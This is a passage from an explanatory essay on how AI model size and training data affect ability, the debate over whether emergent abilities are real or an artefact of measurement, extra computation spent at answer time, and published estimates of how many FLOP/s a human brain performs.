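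DeepMind trained that smaller network and named it Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla also beat GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on most of the tests they shared. These results tested the formula's prediction at a larger scale, because the largest model used to derive it had only 16 billion parameters. An improved training algorithm probably also helped Chinchilla a little.

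The predicted error fell by less than 3 per cent while the exam score rose by 7.6 points, and the formula does not predict how a change in error affects the score. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters also underestimated progress, expecting the best MMLU score to reach 63.4 per cent by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

The formula is also less precise than its fame suggests. The best-known rule from the work is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Two of the team's three methods of estimating the best amount of data support this rule, giving 1.5 to 1.7 trillion tokens for a 67-billion-parameter model. The third method, the formula itself, gives 4.1 trillion, or about 61 per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that reconstructed part of the data, disputes the team's uncertainty ranges, which for one exponent ran only from 0.454 to 0.455.

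By 2026, developers had largely stopped following the 20-token rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company whose model answers millions of questions pays for inference every time, so developers now train small models on far more text than the rule recommends.

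### Why more parameters help

Scott Alexander, the writer of Astral Codex Ten, asks why more storage would improve reasoning. A typical IQ puzzle gives someone a minute to complete a pattern of shapes. Using extra neurons to store more facts would not help, because solving the puzzle requires none. Storing more old puzzles would help little. Alexander points out that someone who practises on thousands of them improves only slightly and still does worse than a genius who has seen far fewer. Extra neurons must therefore do more than store facts and examples.

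One answer is that a bigger network can represent more complicated rules. Suppose a network must approximate the curve y = x² between 0 and 1, using the common type of unit that turns negative totals into zero. Each unit adds one bend, so ten units can draw ten straight pieces. With k equal pieces, the largest error is 1/(4k²), which is 0.25 for one piece, 0.0025 for ten and 0.000025 for a hundred. A method of solving puzzles is also a function, from questions to answers, and a network with too few bends cannot represent a complicated one however many examples it is trained on.

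Some measurements now support the crowding explanation, Alexander's favourite. Researchers call this crowding superposition. A network represents a feature, such as a word or a concept, as a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Two directions in a plane don't interfere if they are at right angles. A third must overlap with at least one of them, and an active feature then makes any feature it overlaps with look slightly active too. The best arrangement of three puts them 120 degrees apart, where the squared overlap between any two is 0.25.

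For v directions in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two is at least (v − m)/(m(v − 1)), which is close to 1/m when v is much bigger than m. For a network that has to fit 50,000 word-pieces into 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.00098. Doubling the width to 2,000 dimensions roughly halves this unavoidable interference, to 0.00048.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested whether storing features in overlapping form could account for scaling laws. They trained a small network to compress many features, some common in the data and others rare, into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. When the training settings led the network to keep only the common features, its error depended on how common the discarded ones were. When the settings led it to keep all the features in overlapping form, its error fell in inverse proportion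 to the layer's width for a wide range of feature frequencies.

They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between the vectors for word-pieces shrank roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the size-related part of the error fell as 1/m^0.91. For the Chinchilla models they inferred an exponent of 0.88. By those figures, doubling a model's width takes 5.7 times the parameters and removes a little under half of the size-related error.

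The match is good evidence that crowding matters, but other explanations also predict an error inversely proportional to width. The tiny network also has no layers that process information, so it shows how well a model stores concepts, not how well it reasons with them. Liu and colleagues expect processing to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers instead of width. Alexander suggests that storage affects reasoning because blurred concepts make each step of a search less accurate, so the mind loses track of the problem before the search ends. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

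A bigger network also finds good solutions more easily. Alexander quotes a friend who argues that when a network has more parts than it needs, many combinations of them work, so training reaches one sooner. If each unit has a 1 per cent chance of starting near something useful, a hundred units have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one that does, and a thousand are almost certain to include one. The friend adds that training doesn't have to hit the answer exactly, because it can try many rough guesses at once and shift weight towards the better ones. In a network that is too small, the guesses share the same few parts, so getting better at one problem makes the network worse at another.

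### Abilities that appeared only in large models

All of these benefits grow gradually, so it was a surprise when developers began to report abilities that appeared suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples. It defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above it.

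The examples involve models from 2020 to 2022. Most of the tests gave the model a few worked examples and then a new question.

| Ability | Parameters where it appeared | Model family |
|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written working in 8-digit addition, after extra training | 40 million | LaMDA |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | 13 billion | GPT-3 |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | 68 billion | LaMDA |
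| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | 175 billion | GPT-3 |
| MMLU exam questions, average of 57 subjects | 175 billion | GPT-3 |
| Answering truthfully where popular myths mislead | 280 billion | Gopher |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 540 billion | PaLM |

The last row is an example of a misleading failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance on that test at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general kind, later passed the test because it was bigger.

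Three-digit addition is the most quoted case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that GPT-3 got 1 per cent of the sums right with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. No GPT-3 model had a size between the last two, so these results don't show whether accuracy jumped at some point, such as 90 billion parameters, or rose steadily.

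Wei and colleagues were more careful than many people who quoted them. They wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property of the ability", and that better data might lower that scale. They also noticed that on six of their tasks, prediction error was already falling in small models whose test scores had not yet risen.

### Ten steps in a row

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed that observation into an explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer requires ten correct steps, and each step is independently correct with probability p, the chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰.

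| Chance of getting each step right | Steps right out of ten, on average | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

On a ten-step task, raising the accuracy of each step from 80 to 95 per cent adds an average of only 1.5 correct steps, but it increases the chance of getting every step right from 11 to 60 per cent. Small tests make the jump look even more sudden. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 per cent will score zero on a hundred questions about nine times out of ten, and so appear to have no ability at all.

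The GPT-3 addition scores fit this account rather well. In Schaeffer's formula, the logarithm of the score shrinks towards zero as a power of the parameter count. A curve of that form with an exponent of 0.9 that passes through 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters gives 0.6 per cent at 6 billion and 78 per cent at 175 billion. The real scores were 1 and 80 per cent. Three points are a weak test of a curve with two adjustable numbers, but the curve fits them without a break. Hoffmann's formula has an exponent of only 0.34 for text in general, so GPT-3's arithmetic improved with size much faster than its prediction of ordinary text.

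Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure explained the sudden jumps by scoring the same answers in different ways. On 2-digit multiplication and 4-digit addition, GPT-3 models' scores jumped with size when the researchers counted only fully correct answers, but improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens were wrong. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, both all-or-nothing. The jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the team replaced one of those measures with a score based on the probability the model gave to the right option.

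The team also produced sudden jumps deliberately. They trained simple networks to reconstruct images, and the error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" appeared suddenly. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

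The paper claims less than its title suggests. It concludes only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, and it states that large models may still have emergent abilities. It also acknowledges that the steps in a real answer are not independent.

### Which jumps survive a better measure?

Some of the replies are weaker than they look. Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 when the right sum is 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Such a model shouldn't be used as a calculator, but the measure is still useful for its purpose, which is to detect whether anything was improving before the full answers came out right.

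Berti and colleagues also think that Schaeffer's team used too strict a cutoff for calling a BIG-Bench result emergent. The cutoff applies to a score that divides the total rise in performance by the typical rise between one model and the next. Schaeffer's team set it at 100, while Berti and colleagues would accept anything above 20. Their example of four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent comes to only 8.5, which is below both cutoffs, but it does show that the score can miss a rise that most people would call a jump.

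A third reply is that performance on some tasks jumped even under measures that give partial credit. One such task is French-to-English translation, which researchers scored with BLEU, a measure based on runs of words that match a reference translation. But Schaeffer's team points out that BLEU is itself abrupt, because it drops to zero if no run of four words matches, so this case is weak evidence that the ability appeared suddenly.

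Better evidence comes from studies that Berti and colleagues review. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and still found sudden gains when they scored them on exam questions by the probability given to the right option. On several tasks, the models stayed near chance until their prediction error fell below a certain value, and then improved quickly. That value was about the same for models of different sizes. If that is right, the threshold depends on how well a model has learned, and making it larger is only one way to reach it.

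Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain why there is evidence for both sudden and gradual gains. They trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on simple tasks such as counting, varying only the random starting weights. Near the critical size, the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not, with few in between, but the share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. A graph with a single network per size can therefore show either a sudden jump or a gradual rise, depending on chance. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous error score instead of pass-or-fail marking. They also identified a minimum size below which only one group existed.

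This is the most helpful result in the dispute, and it fits the idea that bigger networks find good solutions more easily. Its main weakness is that the evidence from language comes from two small models, because training hundreds of frontier models from different starting weights would be too expensive. In the small models, part of the network was reset 80 times and training continued.

Sun and Wang (2025), however, analysed 5,755 models from two snapshots of a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of its twelve benchmarks. Scores rose and dipped with size, and the gains became unreliable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones. But pooling models with different training can hide jumps. If each family of models improves suddenly at a different size, the average across families will rise gradually.

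Whether a model shows an ability also depends on how researchers prompt it. Lu and colleagues (2023) tested four families of models on 22 tasks without worked examples in the prompt, and all but two of the supposed emergent abilities disappeared. Those models are now old, but the lesson about testing still holds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that anyone claiming a jump check that it still appears with a different measure, with easy and hard questions separated, and with a different prompt, and that some mechanism inside the network also changes.

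David Krakauer and colleagues (2025) argue that test scores alone, whether they rise smoothly or abruptly, cannot show whether an ability is emergent. They say a real emergent ability needs a new and simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. According to Berti and colleagues, researchers have found such mechanisms for only a handful of the 137 abilities that Wei listed, and have not looked for them in most of the others. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in continuous measurements of small networks, so a change can be abrupt even when the network is small and the scoring is not pass-or-fail.

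### Minimums that a proof can establish

For some tasks, the minimum network size can be calculated. Suppose a network must memorise a phone book of one million random ten-digit numbers. Each number takes about 33.2 bits, or 33.2 million bits for the whole book, so a network that stores each parameter in 16 bits needs at least 2.1 million parameters. A smaller network has fewer possible parameter settings than there are possible phone books, so no training method could enable it to store every possible book. The network must also see every entry at least once, because the numbers are random and knowing one doesn't help to predict another.

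A network needs a minimum number of parameters to memorize a whole phone book, but its score doesn't jump when it reaches that size. A network with half the required parameters could store about half the phone numbers and would score about 50 per cent. Whether a minimum size produces a jump in score depends on whether partial knowledge earns partial credit.

In the parity task, partial knowledge does not improve accuracy. The network receives a row of 50 random bits and must answer whether an odd number of the bits in three secret positions are 1. With two secret positions, this is the two-input problem that a single unit cannot solve. A network that has found only two of the three positions still scores 50 per cent, because the third bit flips the answer half of the time. There are 19,600 ways to choose three positions from the 50, and about 15.9 million ways to choose six.

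Theorists have proved that any method that learns only from averages over many examples needs a number of steps that grows roughly as n^k to find k secret positions among n. Boaz Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that ordinary networks need about that many steps. The networks' scores stay at chance for most of the training and then rise sharply, but the weights on the right positions grow all along. The jump in ability is real, although the weights change gradually. A fairer way of scoring the answers would not reveal the earlier progress, because a half-trained network's answers contain almost no sign of it.

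Language models may meet a related limit when they learn rare facts. Gu and colleagues (2025), also in Berti's survey, mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share, the model learned essentially none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. They argue that a model uses its limited capacity where it reduces error most, which leaves out rare facts. A larger model has enough capacity to learn them too. The jump also appears in the prediction error on the biographies, so all-or-nothing marking does not explain it.

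### The size needed for an ability moves

These results don't give a fixed number of parameters for any ability people care about. Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to rise above chance on 26 of the MMLU subjects, while Chinchilla did so on 30 subjects with 70 billion parameters and similar training compute. In one study, extra training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only those with at least 68 billion. Shortly afterwards, another team got the benefit in much smaller models with a different design.

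Under Hoffmann's formula, a smaller model can match a larger one's error by training on more text, but only down to a certain size. The formula predicts an error of 1.99 for Gopher. A model with 20 billion parameters would reach that error after 1.1 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion would need 4.1 trillion. The 7-billion model would be 40 times smaller than Gopher and would take about a third of its training compute. Below about 1.6 billion parameters, the formula's term for model size alone exceeds Gopher's whole avoidable error, so no amount of text would be enough. That is a true minimum size for a given error, but it applies only to that data and model design, and it extends the formula well beyond the training runs it was fitted to.

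Small models trained on more and better text can match much larger ones on some tests. Microsoft reported in 2024 that Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 69 per cent on the MMLU exam benchmark, slightly more than Chinchilla, which has 18 times as many. Phi-3-mini trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, or nearly 900 per parameter. Microsoft had also filtered the text heavily and added text written by other models, so the gain came from the quality of the text as well as the quantity. Exam scores may also overstate a small model's abilities. Berti and colleagues note that two models with the same prediction error can differ greatly on tasks unlike their training data. Exam questions are quite like the text that Microsoft chose.

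Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability every year, so using more compute no longer guarantees a better model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training compute, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. OpenAI has not published the figures. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model earns rewards for correct solutions, and less into pretraining a giant network.

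### Buying ability at the time of the answer

A developer can also let a trained model work longer on each question, without changing its parameters or training compute. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion FLOP to produce one token, so a ten-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a thousand times as much.

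Writing out the working helps because a network has a fixed number of layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem with many steps in sequence may need at least about as many layers as steps. Chinchilla has 80 layers, so it can do at most 80 rounds of calculation before it produces a token. When it writes down a partial result and reads it back, it gets another 80 rounds for the next token, so a thousand tokens of working allow 80,000 rounds. The loop in an insect's brain, described earlier, similarly reuses the same connections and takes longer.

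Older arithmetic results suggest that models can add at much smaller sizes when they write out their working. With some extra training, LaMDA models began to benefit from written working on 8-digit addition at 40 million parameters, while GPT-3 needed 175 billion to add 4- and 5-digit numbers without it. The experiments differed in training and in what they counted as success, so the ratio of more than 4,000 between these sizes doesn't measure the effect, though its direction is clear.

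Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write long chains of working, and some systems also generate several attempts and search among them. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 87.7 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, more than human experts did. Because o3 had both extra training and longer working, its score doesn't show how much each contributed. A cleaner test is to compare the same model's answers with and without written steps. Such comparisons showed gains on maths word problems as early as 2022, but only in models with tens of billions of parameters.

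Extra inference might help large models first, as majority voting illustrates. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model picks the right one 60 per cent of the time. If it makes eleven independent attempts and gives the majority answer, it will be right about 75 per cent of the time. A model that is right only 40 per cent of the time falls to about 25 per cent by the same method. Growth that raises accuracy from 40 to 60 per cent on a single attempt therefore raises it from about 25 to 75 per cent with eleven, and more attempts make the rise steeper. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true gain is smaller.

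Longer reasoning also cannot supply facts that a model's parameters never stored. A model that has not memorised a phone number cannot work it out by reasoning longer, unless it can look the number up. Small models with plenty of inference compute should therefore catch up most on problems where the question contains all the necessary information and a wrong answer is easy to spot, such as arithmetic, puzzles and much of programming. They should lag longest on obscure facts.

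## How much computation does a brain do, in a computer's terms?

Counting a language model's operations is easy because programmers specified every step. A brain runs no program, so a researcher first has to choose which events in it count as operations. Depending on that choice, published estimates range from about 10¹² FLOP/s, for simple counts of signals, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for a simulation of single molecules.

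The most thorough attempt to sort through these estimates is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any task a human brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to planning a brick bridge with only a steel bridge to study. An engineer could work out a number of bricks that would be enough, but not the smallest number that would work.

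### Counting events at synapses

A neuron affects other cells only through the signals it sends them. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore ignore much of the chemistry inside the cell. The method that Carlsmith takes most seriously starts with the most important signal, a spike (an action potential) arriving at a synapse:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

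He puts the human brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and the average firing rate at 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Many older estimates used 10 or even 100, since some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second. But each spike uses energy, and in 2003 Peter Lennie calculated from the cortex's energy use that its neurons average about 0.16 spikes a second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings may also overstate the rate, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

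The low estimate is one operation per spike, because a computer can reproduce a spike's effect on the receiving cell's voltage with a single addition. But the effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations for computing this rise and fall and at least 10 more for learning. Carlsmith rounds up to 100 to leave room for things he may have missed.

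| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 10,000 |

On a logarithmic scale, the range for operations per spike is as wide as the ranges for the other two factors combined. If each factor is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on that scale, operations per spike account for two thirds of the variance in the total, and the total has a 90% chance of falling between about 7 × 10¹³ and 1.4 × 10¹⁶. The total reaches either end of its full range only if all three factors are at the same end of theirs.

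The table leaves out an even bigger uncertainty, which is whether synapses need computation between spikes. The formula counts operations only when a spike arrives, but many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, each synapse needs 1,000 updates a second, and the total is at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes that a synapse needs no operations between spikes. That seems right for estimating what a task requires, though ordinary computer hardware often does unnecessary computation for idle connections.

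The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least 1,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, but this calculation may have to run at every time step, so it could take about as much computation as the synapses do. Simulating 10¹¹ neurons with the simplest artificial unit, updated 100 times a second, takes 10¹³ FLOP/s. A popular simplified neuron model by Eugene Izhikevich takes about 10¹⁵. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electrical currents behind a spike, take about 10¹⁷, but Carlsmith thinks they include more detail than the task requires.

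Counting parts can also give a figure that is far too high. Nvidia's V100, a chip widely used for AI when Carlsmith wrote, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick would give 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Brains may have a similar redundancy. One study that Carlsmith cites suggests that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. If so, a computer might not need to track every cell.

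### Scaling up from one part of the brain

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec introduced a second approach, based on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its job is fairly well understood. About 100 million light-sensitive cells feed two further layers of cells, which send the result to the brain along roughly a million axons. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10⁹ calculations a second. He multiplied this by about 100,000 to scale up to the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴ calculations a second.

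Other estimates start from different parts of the brain. Ray Kurzweil used a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum that needed 10⁸ calculations a second, or 10,000 per neuron. Scaling that to 10¹¹ neurons gave him 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Eric Drexler compared the brain with artificial networks that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text, and also concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was probably enough to match the brain. The published estimates of this type that Carlsmith reviews range from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

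These results depend on how closely the machine has to match the tissue. Moravec's figure works out to about 1,000 calculations a second for each axon leaving the retina. Some recent deep networks that predict the spikes of individual retinal cells need at least 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. At that rate the retina alone would take 10¹³ FLOP/s, and Moravec's multiplication would give 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this approach less weight than counting synapses, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. He considers estimates based on the visual cortex weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is not much too low.

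### Energy and communication

Physics limits how much computation a brain can do. Erasing one bit releases at least k × T × ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most that many FLOP/s. Anders Sandberg published a higher ceiling of 1.6 × 10²² in 2016 because he used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, less than half the value at body temperature.

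Real brains are probably far below the ceiling. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷, which is close to the range from counting synapses, though bits and FLOP are different units and the agreement may be partly luck. Carlsmith accepts that the argument is not conclusive, because a machine could in principle calculate without erasing anything, but he still thinks it unlikely that matching a brain would take more computation than the ceiling allows.

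The last method compares how much a brain and a computer communicate. AI Impacts estimated that signals cross between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections in the brain each second. The few computers it compared could perform about 600 FLOP/s for each connection they could follow per second. Multiplying the brain estimates by 600 gives 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (AI Impacts puts the top at 3 × 10¹⁷). The ratio of 600 is the weak point, because it reflects what engineers wanted from supercomputers, and a brain might do far less arithmetic for each signal it sends. Carlsmith covers this method only briefly and did not vet its estimates.

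| Method | FLOP/s | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting events at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Operations per spike, and whether idle synapses count |
| Scaling up from one part | 10¹² to 10¹⁵, higher with recent retina models | How closely the machine must match the tissue |
| Energy limit | at most about 7 × 10²¹ | Only a ceiling |
| Communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Assumes a brain is balanced like a supercomputer |

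Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are his personal probabilities, and he says neuroscientists have no consensus. He also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures.

FLOP/s alone are not enough to reproduce what a brain does. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of its connections since 1986. Any laptop is fast enough to run a simple model of 302 neurons, yet nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations.

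### Imitating one neuron

Most of these estimates treat a neuron as something that adds up its inputs. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, tested how far a cortical neuron departs from that. They used a detailed computer simulation of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, one of the largest types of neuron in the cortex. They gave it random input at its synapses and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond.

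An artificial network needed only one hidden unit to imitate a simple model neuron that adds its inputs and fires at a cutoff, but five to eight layers to imitate the pyramidal cell. The best-known network had seven layers of 128 units. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not, the network assigned a higher spike probability to the first 99.1 per cent of the time. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the research centre where the three scientists worked, gives a figure of 600 to 900 artificial units for one neuron.

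The difficulty came mainly from NMDA receptors. These pass much more current when the voltage around them is already raised, so inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite strengthen each other. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network requires. Every millisecond, the first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps for each of its 128 units, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers take about 0.57 million each. With one addition per multiplication, the total is roughly 18 million FLOP per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of 10¹¹ neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central figure.

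The amount of computation needed to predict something is different from the useful work it does. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but cannot do what a supercomputer does. So the result, even if true, would not mean that the brain's abilities are "much greater than we'd thought", as Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) suggested. The original simulation of the cell took about 2,000 times as much computation as the network that replaced it, but the neuron did not become 2,000 times less powerful when the researchers found a simpler description. An even simpler one may exist, and the researchers themselves treat the size of their network as an upper limit.

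The amount of computation needed also depends on how exact the prediction has to be. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a small two-layer network to predict the average firing rate of a detailed model neuron, and explained 94 per cent of the variation. Most of the seven-layer network's precision is unnecessary if other cells respond mainly to firing rates rather than to the exact millisecond of each spike. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether rates or exact timing matter, and the answer probably differs between parts of the brain.

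Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and now runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a reason to expect that simulating dendrites adds only modestly to the computation. Dendrites branch like a tree, so each input passes through only one branch at each level on its way to the cell body. Suppose a cell has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes one FLOP, and a nonlinear operation takes ten. If its branches do no computation of their own, the cell needs 1,010 FLOP to combine its inputs. If ten branches each combine 100 inputs first, it needs 1,120 FLOP, 11 per cent more. Even if every input had its own branch, the total would be about 11 times as large. The argument is weaker for a model that does arithmetic only when spikes arrive, because it might still have to update every branch every millisecond.

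Multiplying by 10¹¹ also overestimates the total, because it treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, even the tiny ones that make up most of the cerebellum's neurons. Counting only the 16 billion cortical neurons lowers the total to about 3 × 10²⁰, and many of those are smaller than the cell in the study.

The study gives good evidence that a neuron could do more than one artificial unit. How much of that capacity brains use is a separate question, which ELSC leaves to future work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real neuron a task that a network of this size can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical that one neuron could do it.

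Work on human neurons suggests that the extra capacity may be larger in people. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from dendrites in human cortical tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. They found a type of electrical response that is strongest for moderate input and weaker for strong input. In their computer model, this let a single dendrite respond when exactly one of two inputs was active, which no single artificial unit can do.

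Segev suggested in Medical Xpress (2021) comparing mouse and human neurons by the number of network layers needed to imitate each. In a 2024 preprint, Ido Aizenbud, Segev and others made a similar comparison of rat and human neurons. Human pyramidal neurons were harder for networks to imitate, mainly because of their larger, more branched dendrites and their NMDA receptors. A human neuron and a rat neuron may therefore not be equal units in a count. But like the earlier study, this comparison measures how hard a neuron is to imitate, not how much useful work it does.

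### A person and a model side by side

One way to compare a human brain with a model is to match synapses with parameters. By the counts given earlier, the brain has at least 100 synapses for each parameter of the largest networks of 2026. The ratio is smaller in bits. One study of synapse sizes found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and other estimates range from a quarter of a bit to five bits. Developers often store a parameter in 16 bits. At 4.7 bits per synapse and 16 bits per parameter, the brain stores about 30 to 300 times as much information as a network with 10¹² parameters.

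Treating one synapse as one parameter is a reasonable rough rule, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The seven-layer network in the single-neuron study has about 9.2 million weights for 1,278 inputs, or roughly 7,000 per synapse. But those weights mostly describe how that type of cell works, and a simulated brain could store them once and reuse them for every similar neuron. One neuron differs from the next mainly in its connections and their strengths.

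Comparing operations per second gives a different result, because a model uses its connections far more often than a brain does. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog that the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra started with the journalist Kelsey Piper, puts a ten-year-old's brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a leading model at "perhaps" 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The post gives no source for either number, though the first equals Carlsmith's central estimate. At two FLOP per parameter, the model would use about 200 billion parameters for each token.

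Outsiders can't check that second figure because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. Even if they did, size alone would not determine the computation per token, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that does publish such details, reported that its V3 model of 2024 had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion for each token, which takes about 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

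The two figures also have different units, since the brain's is computation per second and the model's is computation per token. To compare them, we can assume the model writes 50 tokens a second.

| | Human brain | Leading model, one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters (rough) |
| Uses of each connection per second | 0.1 to 1 | 50, for those in use |
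| FLOP/s | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, central guess 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ at the blog's figure |

On these numbers, a person has 50 times the computing power of one running copy of the model. Planned Obsolescence used its figures to argue that Anthropic's Claude learned a video game more efficiently than a child would. Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which is close to the time a typical ten-year-old would need, by the post's estimate. In that time, a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a model writing 50 tokens a second would perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸.

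The argument depends on the uncertain estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the child would need only 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and would be more efficient than the model. The child's brain is also controlling a body and processing everything the child sees and hears during those hours. However, the model's training data may have included guides to the game, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train it.

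### Where the conversion breaks down

Two machines with the same FLOP/s can run a brain-like network at very different speeds, because the figure doesn't include the time spent moving data. A synapse stores its strength where it uses it, while a computer usually has to move a network's weights from memory chips to the processor. A model that uses 200 billion one-byte weights for each token has to move 200 gigabytes per step, though the same transfer can serve many users at once. When Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synapses' strengths, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every time step.

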